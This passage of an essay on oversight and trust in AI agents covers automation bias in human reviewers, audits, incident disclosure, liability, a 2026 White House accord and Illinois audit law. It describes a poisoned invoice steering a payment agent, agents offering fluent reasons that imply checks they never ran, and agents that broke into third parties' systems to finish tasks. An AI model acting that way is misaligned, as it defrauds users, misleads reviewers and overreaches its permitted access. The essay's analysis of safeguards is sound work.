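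Research on older kinds of automation explains why a reviewer might wrongly approve an agent's action. Snyk, which sells security tools, traces the risk to a 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who found that people tend to accept automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but imperfect. People without the aid monitored the task better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and correct instruments.

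In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues studied people advised by an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations gave people something to check, but made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations didn't improve the combined performance of people and AI.

An agent can give a fluent reason for almost any payment, and that reason can come from a poisoned invoice. "The supplier changed banks in March, and the new details match its latest letter" sounds like the result of a check even if the agent has checked nothing. The experiments didn't involve agents that handle money, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it would deceive a finance reviewer. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* claims that such incidents already happen in production, but the company sells a defence against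 them. One simple measure it recommends is making high-impact actions look different on screen from routine ones, which could stop reviewers from approving a bank-detail change as quickly as any other request.

### Signals that could justify trust

People who can't examine an agent need evidence from someone who can. Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Evidence for it can include the development process, failure statistics, breach reports and insurance claims. The phrase "in a particular way" is a useful check on any claim that an agent is secure. For example, evidence that an assistant rarely leaks prices doesn't show Harrow Paper whether the assistant pays the right account.

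Independent tests give the most direct evidence if the testers adapt their attacks and test the system as the company runs it. These tests tend to look for harm to the user, but the public also needs tests of whether the agent would break into a third party's system to finish its task.

Incident disclosures reveal problems that tests missed, but the number of incidents is a misleading measure because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The time between detecting an incident and telling the victim is harder to misread, though a developer can also improve that figure by detecting incidents late. Disclosure also carries a security risk, and NIST asked industry which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. A developer can usually limit that risk by telling victims immediately and publishing the technical details after the repair.

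The value of an audit depends on its scope and the auditor's independence. An auditor might confirm that a company has an incident plan without checking whether anyone can stop an agent at night. The public needs to know who chose and paid the auditor, which systems and dates the audit covered, and what the company could remove from the report. The limits OpenAI placed on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack show why these details matter.

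Liability can protect even people who never read a report, because a company that must pay for the harm its agent causes has a reason to prevent it. Shifting that cost to others has the opposite effect. When British banks introduced chip cards, Anderson (2004), in *Ross Anderson's Web Log*, warned that they were moving liability for fraud to merchants and customers, which would remove the banks' incentive to maintain the system properly. The equivalent here would be a contract that makes Harrow Paper bear the loss when its customer's assistant pays a fraudster. Three-quarters of respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey considered automatic refunds for AI-caused financial mistakes very important, so making companies pay has support. But liability helps outsiders only if they can show whose agent caused the loss, and they may need logs that the other side holds. It also does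 little for someone whose medical record has leaked, because payment cannot make the record private again.

None of the four is enough alone. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, disclosure shows where care has failed, and tests and audits can provide evidence before anyone is harmed. Faster notification of victims would probably help outsiders most, because people can't change a password or save a log in response to a breach they haven't heard about.

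### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

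On Hawley's account, signing matters because the companies have made an explicit public commitment, so people can hold them to it and call them untrustworthy if they drop it. Trust also requires reason to believe that the companies will keep the commitment, and for many Americans the signatories' word won't be enough. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. These figures are evidence of demand for outside checks, though not of whether the checks work.

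Illinois law will require audits starting in 2028. A company can't withdraw from a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient, so outsiders have more reason to expect the audits to happen. The delay is a drawback because developers replace models within months, and the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 will probably be out of use long before the requirement begins. The accord could produce audits sooner if the companies act on it.

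Whether an audit is voluntary or required by law, its usefulness depends on whether the auditor can test agents as well as read policies, whether the public sees the findings, and whether a company that fails faces consequences. An audit of a model's developer would also miss much of what matters to Harrow Paper, whose money depends on how its customer connected the model to a mailbox, a ledger and a bank account. The developer's auditor would have no reason to examine those connections.
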